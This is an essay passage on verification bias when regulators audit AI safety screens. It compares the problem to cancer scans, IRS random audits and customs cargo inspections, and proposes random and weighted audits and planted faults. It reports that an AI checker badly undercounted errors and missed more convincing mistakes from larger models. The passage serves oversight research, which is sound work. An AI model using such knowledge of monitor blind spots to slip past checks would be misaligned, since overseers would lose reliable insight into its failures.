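Medical researchers call this verification bias. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an invented example in which 500 people have a scan for cancer. Of the 100 people with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, and 50 of those have cancer. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, and five of those have cancer. The scan seems to have detected 50 of 55 cases, or 91%. But if five in 40 people with normal scans have cancer, there are probably about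 50 cases among all 400. After a similar correction for the 25 people with abnormal scans who had no biopsy, the scan's estimated detection rate is 57%.

The same thing can happen when one AI model checks another. In another experiment, Rajput and colleagues used a small model to answer school math problems and a stronger model to decide which answers to accept. According to the stronger model, about 3% of the final answers were wrong. The true error rate ranged from 14% to 32% as the researchers retrained the small model on corrected answers, which made the small model worse, but the stronger model's figures barely changed.

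A screen can also get worse even if nobody changes it. The same checker accepted 12% of the wrong answers from the smallest model but 55% of those from a model 28 times as large, whose mistakes were more convincing. A screen that worked well on last year's models may therefore miss more faults in this year's.

The remedy is to audit some unflagged events at random. The US tax authority, the IRS, has long done something similar. It audits tax returns that look suspicious, and separately examines about 15,000 returns a year chosen at random within groups of similar taxpayers (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022, *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*). The random audits let it estimate how much tax goes unpaid and discover new kinds of evasion. In the paper's simulations with real tax data, auditing only the most suspicious returns gave a badly biased estimate of total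 underpayment, and even a few random audits greatly reduced the bias.

Random audits are a poor way to find a particular dangerous event. With the better screen, one of the 86.5 unflagged events is dangerous. Ten random audits would cost $10 million and have only about a 12% chance of including it. If all ten found nothing dangerous, as many as a quarter of unflagged events could still plausibly be dangerous. Small samples also give unstable estimates. In Cronin and Vickers's example, finding one missed cancer instead of two would raise the scan's estimated detection rate from 77% to 87%.

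A regulator therefore needs a larger sample and a check that is cheaper than a full audit. It could pool events from several developers and years, and pay outsiders $30,000 to review each one. Among 300 unflagged events, there would be about three or four dangers if the screen catches 80% of them, and about ten if it catches 40%. The reviews would cost $9 million and miss some of these dangers, but they would probably show whether the screen's catch rate is closer to 80% or 40%.

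It can also sample the more suspicious events more heavily, as long as it records each event's chance of being selected. If it reviews half of the events that the screen almost flagged and a tenth of the rest, each danger it finds counts as two in the first group and as ten in the second. Henderson and colleagues tested a method based on this principle. It gave an unbiased estimate of unpaid tax and recovered about as much money as the alternatives, but the estimate varied more from one sample to the next.

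The main objection to random audits is that most of them fall on people who have done nothing wrong. Critics have said this about the IRS, which has been doing fewer random audits. AI developers could fairly complain about a random audit that delayed a safe product by two months. A short review of existing records needn't delay anything, so the regulator can keep full audits for events where the review finds a problem.

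The EU code already requires developers to include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation in their Model Reports, and to supply more if the AI Office asks. If a tenth of the runs were faulty, five samples would have only a 41% chance of including a faulty one, so officials should ask for more.

Random checks show how well targeting works only if someone compares the two sets of results. US customs officers use a computer model to score the risk of cargo containers, about 11 million of which were arriving by sea each year in 2006. *Cargo Container Inspections* (2006), a report by the government's audit office, GAO, found that customs planned to inspect 30,000 shipments at random that year but couldn't compare the results with those of its targeted inspections because it had no system for combining the data. Customs also wasn't yet running covert tests,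 in which officials send a suspicious container through to see whether the model flags it. An AI regulator can avoid the first problem by keeping all its audit results in one database and recording whether each event was selected by the screen or at random. It can avoid the second by planting a few known faults among the events and counting how many the screen flags.
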